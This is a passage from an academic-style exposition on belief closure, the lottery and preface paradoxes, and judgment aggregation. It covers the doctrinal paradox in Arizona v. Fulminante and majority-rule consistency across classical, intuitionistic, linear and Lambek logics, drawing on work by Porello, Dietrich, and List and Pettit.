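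Others keep closure and change the threshold. In *How to believe long conjunctions of beliefs*, Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio show that the conjunction of n beliefs is guaranteed a probability of at least r if each belief has a probability of at least (n + r − 1)/n. For 100 claims and r = 0.95, that is 0.9995. The result is what they call "quasi-dogmatism", the view that we should believe only what is nearly certain. The threshold also rises as the book gets longer, so an author who adds one well-supported claim may no longer be entitled to believe the rest.

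In the lottery, this solution prevents Fay from believing of any particular ticket that it will lose. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025) shows that with n equally likely outcomes, threshold beliefs are closed under conjunction only if the threshold is above (n − 1)/n. With 100 tickets it must be above 0.99, which is exactly the probability that a given ticket loses.

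Closure is easier to achieve if some outcomes are much more probable than others. Suppose a detective gives the butler a probability of 0.6, the gardener 0.3, the cook 0.07 and the driver 0.03. With a threshold of 0.9, her strongest belief is that the butler or the gardener did it, and all her other beliefs follow from it. Flaminio and colleagues prove that, in general, each possibility left open by the strongest belief must be more probable than all the excluded ones together. The example meets this condition because even the gardener, at 0.3, is more probable than the cook and the driver combined, at 0.1.

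The threshold has to suit the case, because at 0.93 the detective would believe "the butler, the gardener or the cook" and "the butler, the gardener or the driver", but not their conjunction, "the butler or the gardener".

*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* discusses a related rule by Hannes Leitgeb, which requires a person's strongest belief to withstand new information. The detective's belief that the butler or the gardener did it meets this requirement. If she learned that the butler was innocent, for example, its probability would fall only to 0.75. But Lissia and Sprenger object that, on Leitgeb's account, someone who writes a book like Gwen's believes that some large number of its claims are true without believing any particular one.

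### Explanation or relabelling

A critic could say that the substructural solution is essentially the same as Kyburg's. Kyburg lets Fay believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that all of them will. The linear logician lets her accept the & conjunction but not the ⊗ conjunction. From a single copy of L1 & L2 & … & L100 she can derive any one conjunct, but never two together, so it does little more than list her individual beliefs.

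The solution also depends on how we write those beliefs down. If L1, L2, … , L100 are separate premises, they entail L1 ⊗ L2 ⊗ … ⊗ L100 without any structural rule, because the comma between premises means ⊗. They are therefore inconsistent with the belief that not every ticket will lose, even in linear logic. Lissia and Sprenger's chain of modus ponens steps also works in linear logic, because the multiplicative conditional obeys modus ponens and the chain uses each premise once.

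So Fay has to hold the single additive belief and use it only once. Since beliefs are not used up, only the reaction could explain why she cannot use it again. But it is unclear when a reaction is large enough to matter. If any fall in a ticket's probability of losing counts, Fay cannot accept that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, although this has a probability of 0.98. If only a fall below 0.95 counts, she may keep adding tickets until she has 81, because even the 81st has a 0.95 probability of losing given that the first 80 lose. Yet the probability that all 81 lose is only 0.19.

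Gwen's book raises a further problem. If she established each claim from different documents, she has separate grounds for each, and the rule for ⊗ joins all 400 claims without contraction. Adding the preface belief to her list does not help if she has never considered whether the book contains errors. Her claims then leave one another's grounds intact, so the revised principle lets her believe their conjunction, which has a probability of about 0.018.

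The best reply starts from the fact that the two conjunctions were not invented for these paradoxes. The same distinction accounts for Lafont's menu and the detective's two reasons for saying "the butler or the gardener", and Porello uses it for votes in which different majorities support A and B. It also explains why closure under conjunction seemed so obvious. The principle is correct for &, and people apply it to ⊗ because English uses "and" for both. Kyburg's solution rejects the principle but does not explain its appeal.

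The reply becomes stronger if we put the probabilities into the logic. Each claim's value is its probability, and a conjunction with & has the value of its least probable part, as in Goertzel's work. A ⊗ B has the value P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative. This is the lower bound from earlier, and Bonzio and colleagues identify it as an operation from Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic. The & conjunction of Fay's 100 beliefs then has the value 0.99, and the ⊗ conjunction has the value 0.

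As with multiplied probabilities, contraction fails on this reading and weakening is safe, so it supports affine logic rather than linear logic.

This also answers the earlier objections. Fay may accept that two tickets will both lose, which has probability 0.98, but not that 81 will all lose, which has probability 0.19. Gwen may derive the conjunction of her 400 claims from her separate grounds, but the derivation doesn't guarantee the conjunction a probability above 0, because 400 risks of 0.01 add up to more than 1. Their beliefs remain jointly inconsistent, as Makinson accepted, but neither has to believe the conjunction.

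With this reply, the substructural solution explains the paradoxes, but much of the explanation now comes from Makinson's arithmetic. Without the numbers, a logic that lacks contraction does not imply that Fay may conjoin five tickets but not six. The logic adds an account of why the same 100 beliefs support one conjunction at no extra risk and another only at a risk that grows with each belief.

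## Majority judgment in classical and intuitionistic logic

Each of Fay's beliefs about the lottery tickets met her standard, but they could not all be true. A group's majority verdicts can conflict in the same way.

### Arizona v. Fulminante

A well-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). While in a federal prison in New York, Oreste Fulminante told a fellow inmate that he had murdered his 11-year-old stepdaughter in Arizona. The inmate, a paid FBI informant, had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. An Arizona court admitted the confession as evidence, convicted Fulminante and sentenced him to death. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial without the confession, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether to uphold that order.

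The decision depended on whether the informant had coerced the confession and whether its use at the trial was harmful, meaning that the state could not show beyond a reasonable doubt that it made no difference. A new trial required a yes to both questions.

| Justices | Coerced? | Harmful? | New trial, by their own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | yes | yes |
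| Scalia | yes | no | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | no | no |
| Souter | no | no answer | no |
| Number of yes votes | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A majority of the Justices found that the confession was coerced, and a majority found that admitting it was harmful, but only four of the nine found both. Justice Kennedy did not think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding on that question "in the interests of providing a clear mandate", so the Court upheld the order for a new trial.

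The Justices had also disagreed about whether harm mattered at all. White and the three who joined him thought a coerced confession always requires a new trial, but the other five outvoted them.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who study law and economics, drew attention to conflicts of this kind in courts with several judges, and the problem became known as the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002) pointed out in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it can affect any group whose members vote on logically connected questions, such as a promotions committee or a political party drawing up a programme.

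### Three voters and three propositions

Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, reduces the case to three Justices, whose answers match those of White, Scalia and Kennedy. If we write A for "the confession was coerced" and B for "its use was harmful", and ask only about A, B and their conjunction, we get this table:

| | A | B | A ∧ B | ¬(A ∧ B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
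| Voter 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |

An agenda is the finite set of propositions on which a group votes. It is closed under negation, so it contains ¬A if it contains A. In this example, its six members are A, B, A ∧ B and their negations. A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that one person, or the group, accepts. The group has an odd number of members, and under majority rule it accepts exactly the propositions that more than half of them accept. In classical logic we also assume that each voter's judgment set is consistent and complete. A complete judgment set contains at least one of every pair A, ¬A on the agenda.

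The group's judgment set in the table is {A, B, ¬(A ∧ B)}, and a short proof shows that it is inconsistent:

```
A ⊢ A        B ⊢ B
-------------------   (∧ on the right)
   A, B ⊢ A ∧ B
-------------------   (¬ on the left)
 A, B, ¬(A ∧ B) ⊢
```

Each voter is consistent, but a different pair supports each of the three propositions. Voters 1 and 2 accept A, voters 1 and 3 accept B, and voters 2 and 3 accept ¬(A ∧ B). No voter accepts all three propositions that the group accepts.

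Majority rule never yields both A and ¬A, because the majorities accepting each would share at least one voter, who would then accept both. If the number of voters is odd and each has a complete judgment set, majority rule also settles every question. Problems arise only when the group's judgments entail something the group rejects.

### Voting on premises or on conclusions

A group can avoid the contradiction by dividing the agenda into premises and conclusions and voting on only one of the two. In the premise-based procedure, it takes a majority vote on each premise and accepts whatever conclusions follow from the accepted premises. In the conclusion-based procedure, each member works out the conclusions alone, and the group votes only on those.

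If A and B are the premises in the table, the premise-based procedure accepts A ∧ B. The conclusion-based procedure accepts ¬(A ∧ B) and gives no verdict on A or on B. Justice Kennedy's vote gave Fulminante the result of the premise-based procedure. If each Justice had voted only on whether to order a new trial, based on their own answers, the Court would have voted five to four against it.

The gap between the two procedures can be much wider than one vote. In an example from List and Pettit, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable.

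| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Under the premise-based procedure, the employees give up the pay rise even though every one of them opposes doing so. Only the group as a whole reasons from the three premises to the conclusion, since no employee accepts all three.

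The premise-based procedure also needs an agreed list of premises. Courts can take this list from legal doctrine, but other groups may disagree about which propositions are basic. Someone who is confident of A and of B will infer A ∧ B, while someone who is more confident that A ∧ B is false will conclude that A or B is false. The premises must also be logically independent, or the votes on them may already produce a contradiction.

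### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

Majority rule might simply be a bad rule. List and Pettit proved that the problem goes deeper, by looking for any rule that turns the members' judgment sets into one for the group and meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of judgment sets, provided that each member's set is complete, consistent and deductively closed (it contains every proposition on the agenda that it entails).
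- **Anonymity.** The result does not depend on who holds which judgment set.
- **Systematicity.** The verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no rule that meets these conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set if the group has at least two members and the agenda contains A, B, A ∧ B and their negations.

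Anonymity and systematicity together mean that two propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same verdict. Suppose first that the number of voters is odd, and that the group consists of the three voters in the table plus pairs in which one person accepts A, B and A ∧ B and the other accepts their negations. Each pair adds one supporter to each of these propositions and to each of their negations. A, B and ¬(A ∧ B) therefore all have the same number of supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it is inconsistent. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept ¬A, ¬B and A ∧ B, which is also inconsistent.

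If the number of voters is even, half of them can accept A ∧ B and the other half its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

The theorem covers many rules besides majority voting, such as unanimity and two-thirds majority, but an argument in Porello shows that majority rule is special. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a proposition matters. If extra votes can never hurt a proposition, there is some number k such that the group accepts exactly the propositions with at least k votes. With an odd number n of voters, the closest split is (n+1)/2 against (n−1)/2. If k were higher than (n+1)/2, that split would leave the question open, and if k were lower, the group would accept both a proposition and its negation. So k is (n+1)/2, which is majority rule.

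A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of its requirements. It can give up anonymity by appointing one member to decide, or systematicity by using the premise-based procedure, which treats conclusions differently from premises. It can also give up universal domain if discussion brings the members' views closer together.

List gives an exact condition for that last case. Suppose we can line up the voters so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of voters is odd, the middle voter is always in the majority, so the group's judgment set is the same as that voter's and is consistent. The three voters in the table can't be lined up this way. Voter 3 disagrees with the other two about A, voter 2 about B, and voter 1 about A ∧ B, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

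### The median property

On some agendas, majority rule never turns consistent individual judgments into inconsistent collective ones. Whether this holds depends on the size of the agenda's minimally inconsistent sets, which are inconsistent sets whose proper subsets are all consistent. For example, {A, B, ¬(A ∧ B)} is minimally inconsistent because any two of its members are consistent. An agenda has the median property when none of its minimally inconsistent sets has more than two members.

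The agenda in the table lacks the median property because it contains {A, B, ¬(A ∧ B)}, a minimally inconsistent set of three propositions. If we remove B and ¬B, the remaining agenda has the property, because its only minimally inconsistent sets are the pairs {A, ¬A}, {A ∧ B, ¬(A ∧ B)} and {¬A, A ∧ B}.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proved that, in classical logic, majority rule always gives a consistent result on an agenda exactly when the agenda has the median property. Porello gives a proof that also works for voters with incomplete judgment sets. Porello assumes an odd number of voters, at least three, and an agenda with no tautologies or contradictions.

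*If the agenda has the median property, the majority is consistent.* Suppose that the majority accepted an inconsistent set. We could remove propositions from it until any further removal would make it consistent, which would leave a minimally inconsistent set. By the median property, this set has at most two members. It can't have only one, since the agenda contains no contradictions, so it has two, C and D. At least (n+1)/2 voters accept each of them. These majorities add up to at least n + 1, and there are only n voters, so somebody accepts both. By weakening, that voter's whole judgment set is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption that each voter's judgment set is consistent.

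*If the agenda lacks the median property, some profile makes the majority inconsistent.* A profile is a list of the voters' judgment sets. Let Y be a minimally inconsistent set on the agenda with at least three members, and choose two of them, C and D. Let the voters accept the following:

| Voters | Accept |
|---|---|
| (n−1)/2 voters | everything in Y except C |
| 1 voter | only C and D |
| (n−1)/2 voters | everything in Y except D |

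Every voter is consistent, because each accepts only a proper subset of Y. C gets (n−1)/2 votes from the last group and one from the single voter, a bare majority of (n+1)/2. D gets the same number from the first group and the single voter. Every other member of Y gets n − 1 votes. So the majority accepts all of Y, and by weakening, the majority's judgment set is inconsistent whatever else it contains.

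With three voters and Y = {A, B, ¬(A ∧ B)}, this is the profile in the earlier table, except that these voters have no opinion on some propositions. We can complete their judgment sets one pair E, ¬E at a time, because a consistent set Γ stays consistent when we add one of the two. Otherwise both Γ, E ⊢ and Γ, ¬E ⊢ would be derivable. The negation rule turns Γ, E ⊢ into Γ ⊢ ¬E, cut with Γ, ¬E ⊢ then gives Γ, Γ ⊢, and contraction gives Γ ⊢, so Γ would have been inconsistent. Completing the sets adds votes and removes none, so the majority still accepts all of Y.

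The proof relies on the fact that any two majorities share a member, while three majorities need not all share one. A higher quota can guarantee a shared member. Porello reports that if the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has k members, the group is always consistent when it accepts only propositions with more than n − n/k votes. The reason is similar to the arithmetic that limited Fay's conjunctions. For each proposition that reaches the quota, fewer than n/k voters do not accept it. Across k such propositions, these voters total fewer than n, so at least one voter accepts them all.

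With k = 2, the quota is an ordinary majority. With k = 3, as on the agenda of A, B and A ∧ B, nine voters need a quota of seven. Six votes are not enough, because nine voters can split into three groups of three, each rejecting a different member of {A, B, ¬(A ∧ B)}, so that every member gets six votes. But higher quotas leave many questions open. With a quota of seven, the Justices could not have decided whether the confession was coerced, which a court cannot easily leave undecided.

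### The same votes in intuitionistic logic

A group might hope to do better with a logic weaker than classical logic. "A or not A" is not a law of intuitionistic logic, so it is natural to let people who reason with it accept neither A nor not A. Porello therefore allows incomplete judgment sets.

The three voters still produce a contradiction in intuitionistic logic. Voter 2 denies B, and ¬B entails ¬(A ∧ B), so she has to reject the conjunction. Voter 3 has to reject it too, because he denies A. The majority therefore accepts A, B and ¬(A ∧ B) as before. The earlier proof that these are inconsistent never has more than one proposition on the right of the turnstile, so it is also a proof in intuitionistic logic.

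The voters can avoid the contradiction by abstaining. If voter 2 accepts A and has no opinion on B or A ∧ B, and voter 3 accepts B and has no opinion on A or A ∧ B, the majority accepts only A and B. These judgments are consistent, but they commit the group to A ∧ B, which its judgment set omits because only voter 1 accepts it. A logic that permits abstention does not help voters who have made up their minds, as Scalia and Kennedy had.

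Porello proves that in intuitionistic logic, too, majority rule is safe exactly on the agendas with the median property. The proof above also works there, because it combines voters' judgments by counting and otherwise needs only weakening on the left.

Replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic does not change which agendas have the median property. In 1929 Valery Glivenko proved that whenever classical propositional logic proves the negation of a formula, intuitionistic logic proves it too. A finite set of propositions is inconsistent exactly when the negation of their conjunction is provable, so the same finite sets are inconsistent in both logics. The median property depends only on which sets are inconsistent. Intuitionistic logic lets us infer less from consistent beliefs (we cannot infer A from ¬¬A, for example), but this cannot make an inconsistent verdict consistent.

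### Other logics that keep weakening

Dietrich (2004), in *A generalised model of judgment aggregation*, extended the theory to a wide range of logics at once. His framework does not specify how a logic defines entailment. It requires only three things:

- Every proposition entails itself.
- Weakening is valid on the left.
- The empty set is consistent, and every consistent set can be extended to a consistent set that contains one of each pair A, ¬A.

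Classical logic, predicate logic and the standard modal logics, which deal with necessity, obligation and knowledge, all meet these conditions. So does intuitionistic logic, since the argument for filling in a voter's gaps works there unchanged.

One of Dietrich's reasons for generalising was that classical logic represents "if" badly. In his example, a country's citizens vote on whether the birth rate is too low for economic stability (A), whether more immigration is needed (B), and whether more immigration is needed if the birth rate is too low (A → B). One third accept all three, one third accept only A, and one third accept only A → B. Majorities accept A and A → B but reject B.

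With the classical conditional, nobody can consistently reject both A and A → B, although we can sensibly deny that the birth rate is too low and also deny that a low birth rate would call for immigration. C. I. Lewis's stricter conditional allows seven consistent, complete judgment sets on this agenda instead of four. But the majority's judgments remain inconsistent, because the stricter conditional still obeys modus ponens, which makes A, A → B and ¬B incompatible.

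The paradox of voting, usually credited to Condorcet, has the same structure. Suppose three people rank x, y and z, from best to worst, as x, y, z; as z, x, y; and as y, z, x. A majority thinks x at least as good as y, a majority thinks y at least as good as z, and a majority denies that x is at least as good as z. Dietrich adds an axiom to the logic stating that preferences are transitive. The majority's three judgments then form a minimally inconsistent set, as A, B and ¬(A ∧ B) do.

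In any logic that meets Dietrich's conditions, a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions can make the majority inconsistent. Suppose the population splits into three equal camps, and each camp rejects a different member of the set and accepts the rest. Each camp is consistent, and by the third condition its judgments can be completed. Every proposition in the set has at least two-thirds support, so the majority accepts them all, and its judgment set is inconsistent by weakening. Conversely, majority rule always gives a consistent result on any finite agenda that contains no such set.

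Dietrich also strengthened List and Pettit's theorem. Besides the minimally inconsistent set of three or more, his version requires two things of the agenda. First, some minimally inconsistent set must become consistent when we negate an even number of its members, as {A, B, ¬(A ∧ B)} does when we negate A and B. Second, some consistent set must become inconsistent when we negate all its members, as {A, ¬(A ∧ B)} does. On such an agenda, the only systematic rules that always turn complete and consistent judgment sets into a complete and consistent group verdict are dictatorships, in which the group adopts the judgment set of one fixed member. List and Pettit had shown only that the rule could not treat all members alike.

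Linear and relevant logic fall outside Dietrich's framework because they give up weakening, so these results leave open whether majorities do better in them. But the proof that A, B and ¬(A ∧ B) are inconsistent uses only two rules, one that derives A ∧ B from A and B, and one that moves a proposition across the turnstile. Any logic that keeps both rules will make the three voters' verdict inconsistent. If "and" means ⊗, the proof does not need weakening.

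## Why giving up weakening does not keep majority verdicts consistent

Suppose the three voters who split over A, B and "A and B" now reason in linear logic, and their third question is about A ⊗ B. If they vote as before, majorities accept A, B and ¬(A ⊗ B), and these are inconsistent:

```
A ⊢ A        B ⊢ B
-------------------   (⊗ on the right)
   A, B ⊢ A ⊗ B
-------------------   (¬ on the left)
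 A, B, ¬(A ⊗ B) ⊢
```

The proof uses every premise exactly once, so it needs neither weakening nor contraction. Both of its rules belong to MLL, the multiplicative fragment of linear logic. Porello concludes that majority rule can produce inconsistent group judgments from consistent individual ones in MLL, and also in MALL and the relevant logic R, which contain all the rules of MLL.

Moving to a weaker logic does not rule out the three voters' judgments either. Each voter's judgments are consistent in classical logic, so they are also consistent in any logic that proves less, and so is every subset of them.

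The weaker logic lets voters combine judgments in more ways. In classical logic, voter 2 has to reject "A and B" because she rejects B. In linear logic, A ⊗ B does not entail B, since A would go unused, so she could accept A ⊗ B and still reject B. But every combination that classical logic allows is still allowed, including the ones that made the majority verdict inconsistent.

Majority verdicts that include conditionals can also be inconsistent without weakening. In Dietrich's example, majorities accept that the birth rate is too low (A) and that a low birth rate would call for more immigration, but deny that more immigration is needed (¬B). The verdict is inconsistent even if we write the conditional as A ⊸ B, because modus ponens for ⊸ uses no structural rule.

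### When the order of premises matters

The Lambek calculus also gives up exchange, so the conjunctions A ⊙ B and B ⊙ A are different propositions. The conditional X \ Y yields Y when X is immediately to its left, and denying X means accepting X \ ⊥, where ⊥ means "false". Agendas and judgment sets become ordered lists. The group accepts a proposition at a given place on the list if a majority accepts it there.

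Porello's agenda lists A, B, A ⊙ B and (A ⊙ B) \ ⊥, in that order. With the usual three voters, the group's list is A, B, (A ⊙ B) \ ⊥, which entails "false":

```
A ⊢ A        B ⊢ B
-------------------   (⊙ on the right)
   A, B ⊢ A ⊙ B              ⊥ ⊢ ⊥
   ----------------------------------   (\ on the left)
         A, B, (A ⊙ B) \ ⊥ ⊢ ⊥
```

If the agenda listed B before A, the same votes would produce the list B, A, (A ⊙ B) \ ⊥. This list is consistent if A and B are unrelated simple propositions, because B followed by A does not yield A ⊙ B. But the group would then contradict itself on an agenda that asked about B ⊙ A instead, so reordering the questions only changes which conjunction causes the problem.

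### Consistent wholes with inconsistent parts

Without weakening, plain consistency is a weak test, since {A, ¬A} becomes consistent when we add an unrelated simple proposition C.

Counting letters helps with the examples that follow. In any sequent derivable in MLL, each letter occurs equally often on both sides, if we count a letter inside a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional as being on the opposite side. This holds because every proof starts from lines like A ⊢ A, which contain each letter once on each side, and no rule adds or removes a letter on one side only. In A, B, ¬(A ⊗ B) ⊢, A and B each occur once on each side. In A, ¬A, C ⊢, C occurs only on the left, so the sequent is not derivable.

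If we require only that each voter's set of accepted propositions be consistent as a whole, a voter may accept both A and ¬A. Majority rule then loses its most basic guarantee, that the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation. Suppose voter 1 accepts {A, ¬A, C}, voter 2 accepts {A, ¬A, ¬C}, and voter 3 accepts only A. Each set is consistent as a whole. But C and ¬C get only one vote each, so the group accepts {A, ¬A}, which is inconsistent. Porello gives an example of this kind in the Lambek calculus.

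Voter 3 abstained on C. If all three voters had to answer, either C or ¬C would win, and the group's judgments would be jointly consistent. Porello avoids this with the proposition C ⊸ 1. Adding the constant 1 to the premises changes nothing, so C ⊸ 1 in effect lets us discard one copy of C.

| | A | ¬A | C | C ⊸ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
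| Voter 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each voter is consistent as a whole. For voter 1 the letter C occurs on only one side, and for each of the others A does. But the majority's four judgments are inconsistent:

```
A ⊢ A
A, ¬A ⊢                  (¬ on the left)
A, ¬A, 1 ⊢               (1 on the left)
A, ¬A, C, C ⊸ 1 ⊢        (⊸ on the left, with C ⊢ C)
```

Voter 1 does not accept C ⊸ 1, but he could accept its negation without becoming inconsistent or changing the result. The agenda even has the median property, since its only minimally inconsistent sets are the pairs of a proposition and its negation. In classical logic, this property would guarantee consistent majority verdicts.

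The opposite error is also possible, because an unrelated question can hide a real conflict. Add C and ¬C to the agenda of A, B, A ⊗ B and their negations. Suppose that every voter answers every question and never accepts both a proposition and its negation. The group then accepts exactly one of C and ¬C, so the letter C occurs just once in its verdict. The verdict as a whole is therefore consistent however people vote, even when it contains A, B and ¬(A ⊗ B). By this test, the Justices' conflicting verdicts on coercion and harm in *Fulminante* would have counted as consistent if they had also voted on an unrelated question.

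### Robust consistency and the restored theorem

Because of these examples, Porello requires voters to be robustly consistent and judges the group by the same standard. The requirement excludes voter 1 in the table, whose judgments include A and ¬A. By this standard, the Justices' conflict also counts as an inconsistency, whatever else they vote on.

With this change, the classical theorem holds again. Porello states it for the Lambek calculus, MLL, MALL and R. Majority rule is guaranteed to turn robustly consistent individual judgments into a robustly consistent verdict exactly when the agenda has the median property. The classical proof uses weakening in two places to infer that a voter's or the group's judgments are inconsistent as a whole because some part of them is. The new proof differs only in those places, because an inconsistent part is enough to violate the new standard.

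In 2013 Porello stated the theorem for MLL, requiring only that each voter's judgments be consistent as a whole. In the proof, Porello showed that some voter accepted two incompatible propositions and inferred that this voter was inconsistent, but that inference needs weakening. Requiring robust consistency repairs the proof.

The result about higher quotas survives too, with the same formula.

The votes used in the second half of the theorem leave some questions open. In classical logic we can fill in the missing answers without making anyone inconsistent, but the proof that we can relies on contraction. Relevant logic keeps contraction, so the same argument works there for robust consistency. In linear logic, which lacks contraction, it can fail.

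For example, suppose Ben holds as a single belief that "today is a holiday, and if today is a holiday the bank is shut", written F = (p ⊸ q) & p, and also denies that the bank is shut (¬q). In linear logic {F, ¬q} is robustly consistent, because deriving q takes two copies of F. But Ben can't consistently answer whether today is a holiday. If he says yes, then F, p and ¬q are inconsistent, because F yields p ⊸ q. If he says no, then F and ¬p are inconsistent, because F yields p.

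Suppose a group votes on F, p and q, and every member must answer every question. The set {F, p, ¬q} is minimally inconsistent, so the agenda lacks the median property, but majority verdicts on it are still always consistent in MALL. Anyone who accepts F has to accept p, and therefore q, so a majority for F is also a majority for p and for q. If F fails, the group accepts ¬F, which is robustly consistent with any answers to the other two questions. In MALL, then, the median property always guarantees consistent majority verdicts, but it is necessary only if members may abstain.

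### Whether an unrelated belief can cure a contradiction

Plain consistency would be a poor norm for believers, who want such a norm to tell them when their beliefs need revising. Someone who believes A, ¬A and C should reconsider A and ¬A, regardless of her belief in C. In linear logic, however, even adding a second contradiction can restore consistency. The set {A, ¬A, B, ¬B} is consistent when A and B are distinct simple propositions, because a proof of its inconsistency would have to pass through A, B ⊢ A, B, and no rule of linear logic yields that sequent. Someone who contradicted herself about the weather could therefore meet the norm by also contradicting herself about the day of the week.

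Makinson also tolerated some inconsistent beliefs, but his reason was that a contradiction might take many beliefs to produce and a lot of work to remove. Plain consistency allows even the most blatant contradiction as long as the person also believes something else.

Linear logic may still be right about contradictions. An unrelated C plays no part in the argument from A and ¬A to a contradiction, and two unrelated contradictions require two arguments. The mistake is to apply a relation that describes single arguments to all of a person's beliefs at once. Testing every part of her beliefs avoids this mistake, as it did for commitment.

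Robust consistency brings back some weakening, since no addition can repair a collection that has an inconsistent part. But it lets us add unused premises only after we have found a contradiction. Weakening as a rule also lets us add them in the middle of a proof, where they can help produce a contradiction that we could not otherwise derive. The additive fragment is safe for majorities because it rules out such proofs.

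Robust consistency is still a strict norm. Gwen, the historian who believes each of her 400 claims and also that they are not all true, violates it if we write "all" with ⊗. The norm does not distinguish her from someone who believes both A and ¬A. A norm for people with many uncertain beliefs would have to distinguish the two cases, perhaps by the size of the smallest inconsistent part of their beliefs, as Makinson's proposal suggests.

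### Majorities and default reasoning

Default logics, which handle cases like Tweety's, also lack weakening, so Dietrich's general framework does not cover them. Xuefeng Wen later extended this kind of framework to a large class of nonmonotonic logics and found that the impossibility results largely still hold.

Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, describe Wen's result as showing that an impossibility of the type Dietrich and Christian List proved persists. Dietrich and List's theorem concerns rules that decide each proposition only by who accepts it, and that accept whatever everyone accepts. On agendas whose propositions have close enough logical connections, the only such rules that always yield complete and consistent verdicts are dictatorships. So even with a default logic, a group that replaced majority rule with another method of voting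 on one proposition at a time would not be guaranteed complete and consistent verdicts.

The model that Wen generalised also covers less demanding rules. In *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin (2007) require the group to decide each premise separately, but for the other propositions they require only that the group respect unanimity. They identify the logical connections among the propositions that still force a dictatorship, or an oligarchy, in which a fixed subgroup decides whatever its members agree on.

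A single default reasoner can run into a similar problem. Many default logics amount to ranking possible situations and believing whatever is true in the highest-ranked ones that fit the reasoner's information. Different principles for handling defaults may lead to different orderings, so a universal default logic would have to combine the rankings, much as an election combines voters' preferences. *Impediments to Universal Default Theories* adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the impossibility of fair voting rules to this case.

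Default logics do not help the three voters because they usually add risky conclusions to the classical ones, so whatever is inconsistent in classical logic remains inconsistent. Linear logic instead removes some classical conclusions.

An unrelated belief also cannot mask a contradiction in a default logic with two common properties, cautious monotony and the principle that an inconsistent set entails everything. In such a logic, an inconsistent set entails any belief C. By cautious monotony, we can then add C without losing any conclusions, so the enlarged set still entails everything. Adding premises to a consistent set can remove conclusions in these logics, but an inconsistent set stays inconsistent.

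Linear logic has neither property, and Porello notes that linear and relevant logic do not fit the general frameworks easily, because they have two kinds of each connective. Wen's results therefore do not settle whether majority verdicts stay consistent in these logics. The answer depends on which "and" the group votes on, since the proof that the three voters' majority verdicts are inconsistent used the rule for ⊗, and & has no corresponding rule.

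## The additive fragment, where majority verdicts stay consistent

Suppose the three voters answer the same questions as before, except that the third is now about A & B. Majorities accept A, B and ¬(A & B). These verdicts are consistent because, without weakening, A and B together do not entail A & B.

In 2013 Porello proved that the same holds on every agenda whose propositions contain only ¬, & and ⊕ (and ⇝, which is defined from ¬ and ⊕). If every voter is consistent in ALL, the additive fragment of linear logic, then so is the majority verdict.

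### Counting propositions

The proof uses a fact that came up in the discussion of A & ¬A, that every sequent derivable in ALL contains exactly two propositions. The size of a sequent is the number of propositions in it, counting both sides. The table gives the size of the sequent that each rule produces from one sequent of size n, or from two of sizes m and n.

| Rule | Size of the result |
|---|---|
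| Axiom A ⊢ A | 2 |
| ¬ on either side; & on the left; ⊕ on the right | n |
| & on the right; ⊕ on the left | n |
| Cut | m + n − 2 |
| ⊗ on the right; ⅋ and ⊸ on the left | m + n − 1 |
| Weakening | n + 1 |
| Contraction | n − 1 |

ALL has only the rules in the first four rows, and none of them can turn sequents of size two into a sequent of another size. By contrast, the right-hand rule for ⊗ combines the premises of both proofs, so it turns A ⊢ A and B ⊢ B, each of size two, into A, B ⊢ A ⊗ B, which has size three.

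Every inconsistent collection in ALL therefore has exactly two members, so every additive agenda has the median property. The earlier proof for such agendas then applies. If the majority accepted both members of an inconsistent pair, some voter would accept both too, contradicting the assumption that each voter is robustly consistent.

Other guarantees of this kind limit the questions a group may ask, but Porello's result limits the inferences instead, since we can write any question of classical propositional logic with ¬, & and ⊕.

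ALL severely limits inference, because an entailment with one conclusion has exactly one premise. We can still infer A from A & B, infer A ⊕ B from A, and exchange ¬(A & B) for ¬A ⊕ ¬B. But no inference combines two premises, so we cannot infer A & B from the separate premises A and B, or use modus ponens for ⇝.

### Restoring weakening or contraction

If we add weakening to ALL, the majority verdict becomes inconsistent:

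```
A ⊢ A                       B ⊢ B
--------- (weakening)       --------- (weakening)
A, B ⊢ A                    A, B ⊢ B
------------------------------------- (& on the right)
            A, B ⊢ A & B
         ------------------  (¬ on the left)
         A, B, ¬(A & B) ⊢
```

Weakening raises the size of each axiom from two to three, which lets the rule for & join them. (Porello's own derivation passes through A ⊗ B, but the additive rules are enough.)

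Robust consistency does not have this effect, because it lets us add premises only after we have found a contradiction. Deriving a contradiction from {A, B, ¬(A & B)} requires weakening first, and no subset of these formulas is inconsistent in ALL.

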